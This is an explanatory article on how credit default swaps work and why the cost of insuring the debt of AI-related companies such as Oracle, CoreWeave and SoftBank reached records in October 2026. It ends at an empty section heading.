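# The record cost of insuring tech company debt in October 2026

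## How default insurance works and how to read its price

In October 2026, the cost of insuring debt against default reached record levels for Oracle, Meta, Nvidia, Alphabet and Amazon, which all either spend heavily on AI data centres or supply them. For CoreWeave, a smaller company that buys AI chips with borrowed money and rents them out, the cost passed 1,000 basis points, or more than $10 a year for every $100 of debt insured.

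These prices come from credit default swaps (CDS). The buyer of a CDS pays a regular premium, and the seller promises to cover the loss on a named borrower's debt if the borrower defaults before the contract ends, usually after about five years. The borrower is almost never a party to the contract. Traders call the yearly premium the spread and quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, of the amount insured. A spread of 100 basis points means the buyer pays $1 a year per $100 insured. Banks started the trade in the early to mid-1990s to reduce the risk on their own loans, according to S&P Global's *CDS Indices Primer* (2025). Unlike ordinary insurance, a CDS doesn't require the buyer to own any of the borrower's debt, and the buyer can close the contract at a profit long before any default.

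### What makes a seller pay

Most contracts use one set of definitions, which the International Swaps and Derivatives Association last overhauled in February 2014 (ISDA, 2014). The definitions set out the "credit events" that oblige the seller to pay. For a North American company, the standard contract recognises only two, bankruptcy and failure to pay. Restructuring, in which lenders agree to accept less interest or principal from a struggling borrower, dropped out of the American contract in 2009, as *Europe prepares for changes to credit default swap contracts* reported at the time. So if CoreWeave negotiated easier terms with its lenders and then kept to them, the lenders would lose money but the sellers of protection would owe nothing.

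The contract also names one legal entity, and a corporate group may have several. A subsidiary can miss a payment without its parent missing one. This matters for CoreWeave, whose $35.1 billion of debt at the end of June included non-recourse loans, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026). Lenders on such loans can claim only against particular assets, not the company as a whole.

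When someone asks whether a credit event has happened, a regional Determinations Committee of dealers and investors decides, rather than the buyer and seller. Its ruling can go against buyers. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 and its rival UBS took it over, the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa decided that the event would not trigger a payout, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA on 15 October 2026.

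If the committee finds a credit event, the defaulted bonds are auctioned, and the auction price is used to settle every contract on that borrower. The seller pays the buyer face value minus the auction price. Before 2009, many buyers had to hand over actual bonds to collect. When contracts covered more debt than the bonds in existence, buyers competing for bonds could push up their price and distort the settlement. The auction removed most of that problem.

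A buyer of $10 million of protection at 1,000 basis points pays $1 million a year. Suppose the borrower goes bankrupt after two years and the auction prices its debt at 40 cents on the dollar. The seller pays the other 60 cents, or $6 million, and the premiums stop. The buyer has spent $2 million and comes out $4 million ahead, less any premium accrued since the last payment date. If the borrower survives all five years, the buyer spends $5 million and receives nothing.

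All of this depends on the seller being able to pay. A clearing house reduces the risk that it can't by standing between the two sides and collecting collateral from both. Reuters' explainer describes CDS as private deals outside any clearing house, but S&P Global, which helps run the auctions and administers the main CDS indices, says most standard contracts now go through clearing.

### The fixed coupon and the upfront payment

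Since 2009, the standard American contract has carried a fixed yearly premium, or coupon, of either 100 or 500 basis points, paid quarterly. A single payment at the start makes up the difference between the coupon and the market price, so a buyer of CoreWeave protection does not pay the quoted 1,000 basis points each year.

Coupons were standardized so that traders could close out a position completely. S&P Global gives the example of a buyer who takes protection at 141 basis points and sees the spread rise to 400. Under the old convention, the buyer could lock in the gain by selling protection at 400 and collecting the difference of 259 basis points a year. But if the borrower defaulted, both contracts would end and the income would stop, so the total profit depended on when the default came. When every contract has the same coupon, the purchase and the sale cancel out exactly, and the buyer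 receives the gain in cash immediately.

The size of the upfront payment follows from a short formula:

Upfront payment ≈ (spread − fixed coupon) × risky annuity × amount insured

The risky annuity is the present value of $1 a year paid until the contract ends or the borrower defaults. It is always less than the number of years left on the contract, because later payments are worth less today and may never arrive. It is smaller for riskier borrowers.

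In October, for example, with CoreWeave's spread near 1,090 basis points, a buyer of $10 million of protection had to pay $1.82 million upfront and then $125,000 a quarter, according to World Journal's *怕AI熱潮翻車 投資人搶買CDS避險 連Nvidia、Meta保費也飆新高* (2026), which drew on the *Financial Times*. The quarterly payments come to $500,000 a year, which is the 500-point coupon. The remaining 590 points are worth $590,000 a year, and dividing $1.82 million by that figure gives a risky annuity of about 3.1 years. This is shorter than the contract's five years partly because of interest rates, but mainly because CoreWeave might default before the contract ends.

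The upfront payment shifts some of the risk of an early default from the seller to the buyer. Over a full five years, this buyer pays about $4.3 million, compared with nearly $5.5 million at 1,090 points a year. But if CoreWeave defaulted after one year, the buyer would already have paid $2.3 million instead of $1.1 million. When the spread is below the coupon, the seller pays the buyer at the outset. In an example from 2020, the buyer of $10 million of protection on an index of junk-rated companies received $761,000 because the coupon was 500 points and the spread was only about 333.

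### From a spread to a probability

News reports often turn a spread into a chance of default. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose that a borrower which has survived so far always faces the same yearly rate of default, h. ISDA makes this assumption in its standard pricing model, under the name of a constant hazard rate. Over any short stretch of time, the seller collects premium at the rate S, the spread, for each dollar insured. Over the same stretch the seller expects to pay out h × (1 − R), where R is the recovery rate, the share of face value that creditors get back after a default. If the price is to cover expected losses and nothing more, the two must be equal:

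S = h × (1 − R), and so h = S / (1 − R)

The equality holds for each stretch of time separately, so the interest rate used for discounting drops out. A borrower with a constant default rate h survives five years with probability exp(−5h). The chance of default within five years is what is left:

P = 1 − exp(−5S / (1 − R))

Oracle, the database company that has become a large builder of AI data centres, was quoted at 288 basis points in mid-October, or 0.0288 as a decimal. The usual assumed recovery rate is 40%, which is ISDA's setting for the senior debt of North American companies. With these inputs, h is 0.0288 / 0.6, or 4.8% a year, and P is about 21%. The table repeats the calculation for Meta at 104 basis points and CoreWeave at 1,000, and shows how the results change with the assumed recovery rate.

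| Borrower and spread | 20% recovery | 40% recovery | 50% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 104 basis points | 6% | 8% | 10% |
| Oracle, 288 basis points | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| CoreWeave, 1,000 basis points | 46% | 57% | 63% |

Assuming a higher recovery rate makes default seem more likely because the premium is fixed. If each default costs the seller less, defaults must be more frequent to account for the same premium. The choice of recovery rate changes the implied probability of default by a few percentage points for Meta and by 17 for CoreWeave, and nobody knows what CoreWeave's bonds would fetch in an auction. The 40% rate is a convention, at best an estimate for companies that are unlikely to default. For Japanese companies, such as the technology investor SoftBank, ISDA sets the rate at 35%.

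Gavan Nolan, an executive director for fixed-income pricing at S&P Global Market Intelligence, said in October that when spreads exceed 1,000 basis points, the price depends mainly on how much bondholders expect to get back. If default were certain and about to happen, protection would be worth exactly 1 − R, so its price would depend only on the recovery rate, R.

Reuters reported about a 63% chance of default for CoreWeave in mid-October, above the 57% in the table. Either a 50% recovery rate at 1,000 basis points or a higher spread would produce that figure. The first version of the Reuters explainer gave the 63% with a spread "above 1,000", while the later one, KSL's *Explainer-Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?*, kept the 63% but gave a spread of over 1,100. At 1,100 and 40% recovery, the formula gives 60%. Two details of the real contract explain most of the remaining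 gap. In mid-October a "five-year" contract had slightly more than five years to run, and the premium accrues on a 360-day year. With both included, a spread of 1,140, which CoreWeave touched on 15 October, gives 63%.

The second explanation is more likely. *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German market report, relayed a Reuters-based figure that put CoreWeave's chance of default at 68% by 25 November, with the spread at 1,314 basis points. A 40% recovery rate gives almost exactly that figure, while a 50% rate would give 73%. In July, Protos' *Credit default swaps forecast AI bankruptcies* put the chance at roughly 50% with the spread at 855 basis points, which also matches the standard 40% recovery rate. However, Realtid's *Wall Street köper skydd mot AI-krasch* cited a Reuters figure of 64% at exactly 1,000 basis points, which requires a recovery rate of about 51%. These percentages are hard to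 compare unless each is given with its spread and recovery rate.

### Why the result is not a forecast

Sellers of protection charge more than their expected losses, although the derivation assumes that the premium covers only those losses. If a seller is convinced that Oracle has a 1% chance of defaulting in any year, the expected loss on $10 million of protection, with 40% recovery, is $60,000 a year. A premium of $60,000 would not compensate the seller for the risk of losing $6 million at once, quite possibly in the same month as everything else connected with AI was losing value. The seller also has to tie up collateral and may find it expensive to exit the contract.

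At 288 basis points, this seller collects $288,000 a year. If the seller's 1% estimate is right, $228,000 of that is reward for bearing risk. The formula treats the whole premium as expected loss, so it gives a 21% chance of default over five years, while the seller believes the chance is about 5%. The 1% is an invented number, and nobody can observe the true split for Oracle or any other company, but the formula probably overstates the chance of default. *AI债务风险骤升* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site Eastmoney, gives the same caution about a November figure of more than 70% for CoreWeave, noting that such probabilities include the compensation investors demand for risk and are usually well above the actual default rate.

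A spread can therefore rise without anyone changing their opinion of the borrower, because sellers may want more for the same risk. Nolan thought something like this was happening in October. He said the financing behind the technology companies was complex and interlinked, and the market was charging an additional premium for that.

### How a buyer profits without a default

Oracle's spread stood at 144 basis points at the start of 2026 and at 322 later in October. Someone holding $10 million of protection at 144 owned something that new buyers could get only at 322. The value of that advantage is roughly the change in the spread, multiplied by the risky annuity and the amount insured. For a borrower at Oracle's level the annuity is about four years of premiums:

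0.0178 × 4 × $10 million ≈ $0.7 million

The holder can collect the money by closing the contract with a dealer or selling the same protection to someone else, even though Oracle has paid every bondholder on time. The figure slightly overstates the gain for a buyer who had held the contract since January, because about nine months of protection would have expired and the buyer would have paid premiums for those months. Whoever sold at 144 was down by about the same amount, and a buyer who kept the contract would lose the gain if the price fell back to 144.

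Many buyers planned this trade from the beginning. In November 2025, when Oracle's spread was 111 basis points, *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes*, a Bloomberg report in Mint, said few people expected the company to default soon. The buyers expected that if confidence in AI fell, Oracle's spread would jump and the profit would offset their losses elsewhere. This demand raises the spread just as fear of bankruptcy does, and it is impossible to tell from the price alone which of the two is responsible.

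### Whose quote, and a record since when

Published prices for this insurance differ. On 15 October Bloomberg, using ICE Data Services, reported CoreWeave's price as high as 1,194.5 basis points. CNBC reported it above 1,140 and later that day near 1,038, as UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* relayed. Reuters, using S&P Global Market Intelligence, put it above 1,000 in the explainer that CNA carried and above 1,100 in the later version. Oracle was at 288 in one report and 282 in another. The implied probabilities of default also differed. The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* cited 60% from ICE on the day that Reuters reported 63%.

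Part of the difference is timing. CoreWeave's price was moving by a hundred points within hours, so an intraday high and an afternoon reading could differ even when they came from the same supplier. The rest arises because CDS trade privately through dealers, unlike shares, which trade on an exchange that publishes each price. Each data company assembles its figure from the dealer quotes and trades it can see. On a day with few trades in a company's CDS, that figure is based largely on quotes and judgement.

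*Are All Credit Default Swap Databases Equal?* (Mayordomo, Peña and Schwartz, 2014) compared CDS prices from five sources, including Reuters and Markit (now part of S&P Global), for the most heavily traded companies between 2004 and 2010. The gaps between sources were systematic, varying with financing costs, global risk and features of the individual company. An earlier version of the paper, from 2010, also reported that the sources differed more when there were fewer actual transaction prices. The sample covered the most liquid part of the market, so the gaps are probably wider for CoreWeave and the newer technology contracts.

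Anyone tracking a company over weeks is safer using one supplier's data. The price of insuring Oracle's debt was 376.5 basis points on 25 November in S&P's data and 393 on 4 December in ICE's. *Oracle Anleihen*, the German report that gives both figures, warns that they are comparable only as a trend. Either supplier's own series could show a smaller or larger rise than the 16.5 points between them.

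The meaning of "record" also depends on how far back the series goes. Oracle's covers the 2008 financial crisis, and its spread of 356 basis points in November was far above its peak then, according to HeadTopics' *オラクルのCDS過去最高、OpenAI依存と電力不足で財務リスク顕在化*, a repost of a Business Insider Japan article. Nvidia's contracts began trading only in November 2025, according to ICE's data, and those on SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, began in late June 2026, at 110 basis points. Nvidia's October record of 101 was therefore its highest price in eleven months, and SpaceX's 226 was its highest in under four. Neither contract existed during the 2008 crisis or the 2020 pandemic sell-off, so neither series includes an earlier panic to compare with October.

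## What happened in October 2026 and why

The October records followed about a year of rising prices. In mid-November 2025 the five-year contract on Oracle cost 111 basis points, triple its price a few months earlier. A week later it cost 125, the most in three years. Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger, credit analysts at Morgan Stanley, thought it could approach 200 in 2026 unless Oracle explained more clearly how it would pay for its data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025). The highest price in ICE's records was then 198, from 2008.

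In mid-July 2026 the cost of insuring Oracle's debt was 189 basis points, compared with 51 for American investment-grade companies in general (those rated BBB- or better), according to the Japanese bank MUFG (2026). Within two weeks Oracle's cost was above 210. On 27 July the *Financial Times* reported record costs for Oracle, Nvidia, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, SpaceX and the chip maker Broadcom, according to a summary in Financial News' *Bond Market Flashing Warning Lights Over AI Investment* (2026).

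Several pieces of bad news had arrived close together. Cheap Chinese AI models had made traders less sure that renting out computing power would stay profitable, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026). Alphabet had reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed in 2004, meaning that its capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and chips, exceeded the cash its business generated. Then Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion to help OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lease computing capacity. The price of Nvidia's contract rose about 14 basis points in a day, its largest jump since trading began, and ended up at double its level at the start of July, as Protos reported.

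Few analysts took the July records as a warning of default. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (2026) called the risk of default "extremely remote" at the hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest cloud data centres), except Oracle. MSCI also found that since about 21 July, the extra yield on these companies' debt had tended to rise when their shares fell. That is normal for junk-rated companies, where a bad quarter can make default noticeably more likely, but unusual for highly rated ones. MSCI suggested that investors had started to trade AI as one theme across shares and bonds.

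Most of the rise in the cost of insuring Meta's and Nvidia's debt between January and October had happened by the end of July. Business Today's *Nearly $500 billion in debt issued in 2026* (2026) put Meta at about 95 basis points on 28 July, up 39 since the start of the year, and Nvidia at 82, up 32. Their October highs were only another 13 and 19 points above that. But Oracle rose about 70 points in the first seven months of the year and more than 100 in the next three.

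### October by date

The trouble in October first showed in CoreWeave's bonds. On Tuesday 13 October the technology investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote on X that the yield on the company's 2032 bonds had reached 15%, and Elon Musk replied "yikes", according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*. A bond's yield rises as its price falls, and a yield that high usually means investors doubt they will be repaid in full.

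The next morning the US government reported higher inflation than economists had forecast. CoreWeave's shares fell about 15% that day and Oracle's 8.8%, as The Straits Times' *Nasdaq ends sharply lower as hot inflation data stirs rate-hike worries* (2026) reported. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, lost 4.3%. It was its sixth fall in a row, and the six together removed 11.6% of its value, or more than $1.6 trillion, according to CNA.

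CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, tried to reassure staff in a memo the same day. He wrote that the company's backlog, meaning contracted revenue it had not yet earned, was more than enough to support its debts. He also thought rivals' troubled share listings and debt sales were affecting how people saw CoreWeave, according to The Standard's *CoreWeave CEO notes strong backlog in memo to reassure staff*.

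On Thursday 15 October the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds briefly passed 16%. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reported that the cost of insuring debt against default reached records for CoreWeave, Oracle, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia. The cost for SoftBank reached 424, which was high but below its 2022 levels.

By Monday 19 October the cost of insuring Oracle's debt had risen to 322. CoreWeave's, at about 1,090, was slightly below its peak of the previous Thursday, so the increases had shifted to borrowers with better credit ratings.

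On 26 October Meta announced a $95 billion share sale and SpaceX announced a $40 billion deal to finance chips, according to NDTV Profit's *Goldman's $210 Billion Day Of Deals Driven By AI Financing Fever*. A day later Bloomberg reported that Broadcom had arranged $63 billion to help finance chips for the AI developer Anthropic. After disappointing results from Alphabet, the contracts on Broadcom and SpaceX closed at record highs on 29 October, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

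| Date | Company | Spread in basis points | Data provider | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Oracle | 111 | ICE | Mint |
| 27 July 2026 | Nvidia | 82 | ICE | Protos |
| 28 July | Oracle | about 215 | S&P Global and LSEG | Business Today |
| 28 July | Meta | about 95 | S&P Global and LSEG | Business Today |
| 15 October | Oracle | 288 | S&P Global | KSL |
| 15 October | SoftBank | 424 | Reuters figure | KSL |
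| 15 October | CoreWeave | above 1,100 | S&P Global | Realtid |
| 19 October | Oracle | 322 | *Financial Times* figure | Realtid |
| About 19 October | Meta | 108 | *Financial Times* figure | World Journal |
| About 19 October | Nvidia | 101 | *Financial Times* figure | World Journal |
| About 19 October | SpaceX | 226 | *Financial Times* figure | World Journal |
| 29 October | Broadcom | 175.4 | ICE, closing price | Business Standard |
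| 29 October | SpaceX | 266.5 | ICE, closing price | Business Standard |
| 29 October | Alphabet | about 84 | ICE | Business Standard |

Some of Oracle's 34-point rise between 15 and 19 October may be a difference between data providers, though the direction is not in doubt.

By early December none of these companies had defaulted or signalled that it would, but the cost of insuring their debt kept rising. The price of Oracle's five-year credit default swaps reached another record on 4 December, 384.87 in Markit's data, according to CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*.

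### The inflation report

BCA Research, an investment research firm, said the inflation report triggered CoreWeave's fall. Its analysts called the company "a highly indebted play on future data centre demand" and said it was more sensitive to interest rates than most of the technology sector, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed CoreWeave stock, bond set for weekly plunge*.

Annual consumer price inflation rose from 3.4% in August to 3.7% in September. The Federal Reserve had already raised its main interest rate in September, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, its first increase of the year. After the inflation report, traders thought a second increase at the end of October was more likely. Their estimate of the chance rose from 22% on Tuesday to between about 35% (Kiplinger, *Nasdaq Nosedives as AI Boosts Consumer Prices*) and 43% (Financial Express, *US Treasury yields swing sharply*)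 on Wednesday. The ten-year Treasury yield, a benchmark for long-term borrowing costs, briefly passed 5.32%.

But economists had expected annual inflation of 3.6%, as Hindustan Times' *US Treasury yields fall* noted, so the surprise was a tenth of a percentage point. That is a small surprise to explain a 15% fall in a share price. The timing also weakens the explanation, because prices were falling before the report came out. CoreWeave's 2032 bonds had reached a 15% yield the evening before. Its 2031 bonds were on course that week for their fifth straight weekly decline, so their slide began in mid-September. Chip shares had been falling for five sessions.

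Government bond yields are further evidence that interest rates don't fully explain the sell-off. The ten-year Treasury yield ended Wednesday lower than it began, at about 5.19%, and dropped to about 5.1% on Thursday as investors moved out of technology shares and into safer assets. Over the same two days, the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds rose from about 14.9% to more than 16%. Interest rates alone should have moved the two yields together, so lenders were asking for more to take the risk of CoreWeave in particular. The inflation report probably explains the timing of the sell-off, but much less of its size.

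Higher rates still do damage, but more slowly, because a company that spends more than it earns has to keep borrowing at the going rate. In June CoreWeave sold bonds at a yield of 9.675%, and by mid-October investors wanted about 15% to hold them, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. At those rates, annual interest on a new $1 billion loan would rise from roughly $97 million to $150 million. Interest on the fixed-rate bonds the company has already sold does not change. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore relied on a similar distinction when they argued that the market was wrong to treat a higher yield on traded bonds as proof that the business had stopped working.

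AI may also be adding to the inflation that makes AI more expensive to finance. Pooja Sriram, an economist at Barclays, listed AI-related price pressures among the risks to inflation, alongside energy costs and strong consumer spending.

Larry Holzenthaler, a portfolio manager at Catalyst Funds, thought the October sell-off was an overreaction. He said investors had been too optimistic in June, when they overlooked or played down CoreWeave's need for outside money and the risk that its chips would become obsolete, though both were already visible. Max Frumes, who heads distressed-debt coverage at the data company 9fin, also saw a change in how lenders judged familiar facts, but he expected it to last. He called it a turning point in the price and availability of credit for AI, and predicted that other AI debt would follow CoreWeave's into distress. So far, Oracle's new record in December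 fits Frumes' view better.

### How much AI companies borrowed

Goldman Sachs counted $322 billion of AI-related debt in the world's corporate bond and loan markets in all of 2025. The 2026 total had reached $489 billion by late July and $687 billion by 3 November, according to The Tribune's *AI-related debt exposure touches USD 687 billion as financing commitments mount*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for $296 billion of the November figure.

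Other banks get smaller totals because they count different things. Morgan Stanley put AI-related bond sales at about $466 billion by mid-October, up from $101 billion in the same part of 2025, according to World Journal. Goldman Sachs' total is also far above its own figure for 2025. The bond manager PIMCO estimated that the sector would borrow between $300 billion and $570 billion over the year, a wide range that shows how unsettled the definition is.

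Borrowing also exceeded forecasts. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that analysts expected the five largest cloud companies to sell $175 billion of bonds in 2026. Goldman Sachs had forecast $250 billion of debt for the full year from its group of five companies, which passed that total with two months left in the year.

These companies borrow because their spending has outgrown the cash from their existing businesses. JPMorgan estimated that hyperscalers would spend about $800 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and possibly more than $1 trillion a year by 2027. Lenders have little reason to care whether data centres make money as long as a company can pay for them out of its own cash. Once spending exceeds that cash, the company has to raise the difference from lenders or shareholders, and lenders start to ask when the spending will end. David Brown, co-chief investment officer at the asset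 manager Neuberger Berman, said in July that the biggest question was how long the spending would last and when cash flow would turn positive again. He said the bond market was weak because nobody could answer that question.

Companies have also made large commitments that don't yet appear as debt. Goldman Sachs put the five hyperscalers' lease commitments at $1.7 trillion, about three-quarters of them on leases that have not started. It counted another $1.9 trillion of purchases that the companies can't cancel, such as servers, electricity and other firms' computing capacity. Of that, $685 billion is due by the end of 2027. Some of this overlaps with the capital expenditure that analysts already forecast, so adding the totals would overstate the burden.

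Goldman Sachs thought market saturation, more than cost, was the main limit on further borrowing. A bond fund can put only so much of its money into one company or industry. As it approaches that limit, it will buy new bonds only at a lower price or with insurance against default. Both responses push up the price of that insurance.

The pace of borrowing in the autumn supports this explanation. Goldman Sachs' totals imply that AI companies borrowed about $17 billion a week up to late July and about $13 billion a week from then until early November. Oracle's spread rose by half between late July and 19 October, even though AI companies were borrowing more slowly than before. The flow of new bonds alone can't account for that rise, so the debt that investors already held, and the debt they expected, probably mattered more.

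Oracle provided a small test of this on 28 October, when it said it would raise only $20 billion more over the next several years, through debt and shares combined. Its spread then fell by the most in nearly nine months. Oracle had changed how much more it expected to raise from investors, while its customers and data centres were the same as the day before.

### Gartner's warning

On 14 October, the day of the inflation report, the research firm Gartner published a forecast that AI infrastructure would not earn enough to justify its cost. Gartner expected AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on it in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). The owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced spending and financing costs and earn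 a 12% return, but Gartner expected no more than $3.6 trillion. It concluded that more than $3.5 trillion of the spending could be exposed to impairment by the end of 2030, meaning that the owners might have to admit their assets were worth less than they had paid.

Gartner was most pessimistic about neoclouds, the newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips. It expected spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to earn back the cost of their current chips before better ones replaced them. Hyperscalers have other large businesses that could support the investment for years.

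The forecast is weaker evidence of future defaults than the headlines suggested. Much of the $8.5 trillion depends on Gartner's assumption that investors require a 12% return. A data centre that earned 6% would disappoint its shareholders and might be written down, but it could still pay its lenders. Reuters reported that about 80% of neoclouds could "shut down" by 2030, while Gartner wrote that more than 80% would "cease independent operations". That includes companies bought by stronger rivals, and lenders to the acquired companies might be safer afterwards.

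John Lovelock, Gartner's chief forecaster, went further on 19 October and said that the industry already had more computing capacity than demand, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for producing advanced chips, had said on 14 October that it would struggle to meet demand in 2027 and 2028, which is hard to reconcile with Lovelock's claim. But orders for machines show what companies plan to build, and Lovelock worried that they were planning to build too much.

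Gartner published its forecast on the same day as the inflation report, so share prices alone don't show how much effect each had. Analysts at the research firm Wolfe said markets were nervous before the forecast appeared.

### SoftBank

SoftBank's lenders are exposed to AI mainly through the company's shareholdings. SoftBank owns about 90% of the chip designer Arm, and by October it had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for a stake of about 13%. It paid $30 billion of that in 2026, in instalments of $10 billion in April, July and October.

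SoftBank at first relied on a $40 billion short-term loan facility signed in March. It drew $30 billion, repaid that by mid-September and replaced it with longer-term debt. In the three months to the end of September, SoftBank raised $56.5 billion, a company record, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). This included an $11.9 billion two-year loan from about 20 banks (Business Standard, *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*, 2026) and $11.1 billion of dollar and euro bonds at interest rates of up to 9.75%. SoftBank used money from the bonds to pay the October instalment.

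The lenders' claims differ from loan to loan. Banks that lent against SoftBank's Arm shares under a $25 billion facility can take the shares if the borrower does not repay, but they cannot pursue SoftBank Group for any shortfall. No lender holds SoftBank's OpenAI shares as collateral. In April SoftBank sought a $10 billion loan secured on them, as The Paypers' *SoftBank seeks USD 10 bln OpenAI-backed loan* (2026) reported. It eventually got a $10 billion loan with cash as collateral and a guarantee from SoftBank Group. Under that loan's terms, SoftBank may have to add collateral or repay early if the value of OpenAI's shares drops far enough.

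SoftBank's default swaps insure its senior bonds, whose holders depend on the value of the assets left after secured lenders have taken their share. SoftBank argues that its assets far exceed its debt. At the end of September its debt, by its own adjusted measure, equalled 15.9% of the value of its holdings, against a normal ceiling of 25%. It also reported a cash position of about $32 billion, although that figure includes investments and undrawn loans. The weaker part of its argument is the value of the holdings. SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion, having paid $54.6 billion for it by then, and no public market has tested that price.

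SoftBank's spread was about 302 basis points in November 2025, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank CDS Widens, Rakuten Narrows as Credit Views Diverge* (2025), and about 360 in April 2026. Between those dates, the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on SoftBank to negative because so much of the group's money was going into one company. On 6 November the spread reached 466, the highest since October 2022, according to The Standard's *SoftBank credit risk jumps to 4-year high as AI fears roil market*. OpenAI had put off its share listing until 2027, which delayed SoftBank's chance to sell at a public price, and SoftBank was paying record yields on its new debt.

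Politics added to the pressure that week. The Democrats had made large gains in the US midterm elections, and Rolf Bulk, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, estimated that a third of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 was in states whose governors might now slow construction. SoftBank develops data centres through a subsidiary, SB Energy, which had filed in September to sell shares. Bridge reports in *SoftBank credit risk jumps to 4-year high* that the filing disclosed that SB Energy had no data centres in operation and depended heavily on OpenAI.

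SoftBank then reported a net loss of about $7 billion for the July to September quarter. More than half of the loss came from a $3.7 billion charge after the group changed its plans for buying power equipment. On 20 November its shares fell 14.5% in a day. The spread rose 35 points to 501 on 25 November and reached 534.6 the next day, according to The Business Times' *Investors see rising risk of SoftBank default*, which put the implied chance of default within five years at 34.8%. The standard formula gives a similar figure with the 35% recovery rate for Japanese companies.

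SoftBank's creditors had another shock on 4 December, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had missed its own fourth-quarter revenue target by nearly 20%. One of the bonds SoftBank had sold in September, paying 9.25% interest, fell to a record low of 90.75 cents on the dollar, according to *SoftBank Anleihe 2032* (2026).

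## CoreWeave: interest costs above operating profit

CoreWeave signs a contract to supply a customer such as Meta or Microsoft with computing power for several years. It borrows against the payments the customer has promised, uses the money to buy Nvidia chips, and installs them in data centres. The customer's rent has to cover electricity, staff, interest and loan repayments. CoreWeave needs to finish repaying the loan while the chips still earn a good rent, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. The company grew from three data centres to 51 in four years this way, according to *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026).

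In one week in April 2026, CoreWeave announced a $21 billion contract with Meta and raised about $3.5 billion from convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares, Fortune (2026) reported. It also increased the size of a junk bond sale because demand was strong. By the end of the month it was due to have sold $2.75 billion of these bonds, which pay 9.75% and fall due in 2031, according to its lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis (2026). CoreWeave owes interest on the new debt from the start, but the Meta contract runs from 2027 to 2032. While the company grows this fast, its interest costs will rise before its rental income does.

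### Secured loans and unsecured bonds

For its large contracts, CoreWeave usually sets up a subsidiary that owns the chips and takes out the loan. In March it announced a loan of up to $8.5 billion to one such subsidiary. The lenders have a claim on nearly all of the subsidiary's assets but not on the parent company, because the loan is non-recourse.

The parent, CoreWeave, Inc., also sells bonds in its own name. These are unsecured, so their holders have no claim on any particular chip or contract. The table compares the 9.75% bonds with three of the subsidiaries' loans. The benchmark is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a standard base rate for dollar loans.

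| Debt sold in 2026 | Borrower | Backing | Interest rate | Credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5 billion loan, March | Subsidiary | Chips and a customer contract | Benchmark + 2.25 points, or about 5.9% fixed | A3 (investment grade) |
| $2.6 billion loan, August | Subsidiary | Chips and shorter customer contracts | Benchmark + 5.5 points | Ba2 (junk) |
| $4.35 billion loan, December | Separate entity | Chips serving a Meta contract | Benchmark + 3 points | Investment grade |
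| $2.75 billion bonds, April | Parent | None | 9.75% | B1 (junk) |

Lenders charge less when a strong customer has promised to pay for the whole life of the loan. The August loan lasts about five years, but the contracts behind it average only three. CoreWeave said the lenders were willing to bear the "renewal risk", the risk that nobody rents the chips at a good price once the contracts end. They charged 3.25 percentage points more than the lenders in March did.

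If CoreWeave went bankrupt, the parent's bondholders would have a claim only on what the subsidiaries had left after repaying their own lenders. Suppose a subsidiary still owes $600 million and its chips and contracts sell for $500 million. Its lenders take all of it and the bondholders get nothing. If the sale raises $700 million, the remaining $100 million goes to the parent for its creditors to share. Some of CoreWeave's loans also let lenders claim any shortfall from the parent, so they could be sharing that money with the bondholders.

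CoreWeave's credit ratings are also weak. S&P rated the company B+ in October, according to ABC Money, but its 9.75% bonds had a B rating in November, according to the German market report *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026). A rating agency usually rates a bond below its issuer when it expects bondholders to recover relatively little in a default.

Default swaps quoted on a company like CoreWeave normally cover the parent's senior unsecured debt. On that basis, a subsidiary's default on a non-recourse loan would not by itself trigger a payout. CoreWeave is not a party to the swaps, so its financial reports don't define what they cover.

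The price on 25 November implies a 68% chance of default under the usual assumption that the unsecured bonds would fetch 40 cents on the dollar, but about 57% if they would fetch only 20. The record price of insuring CoreWeave's debt may therefore partly reflect how little its bondholders would recover in a default.

### The third quarter of 2026

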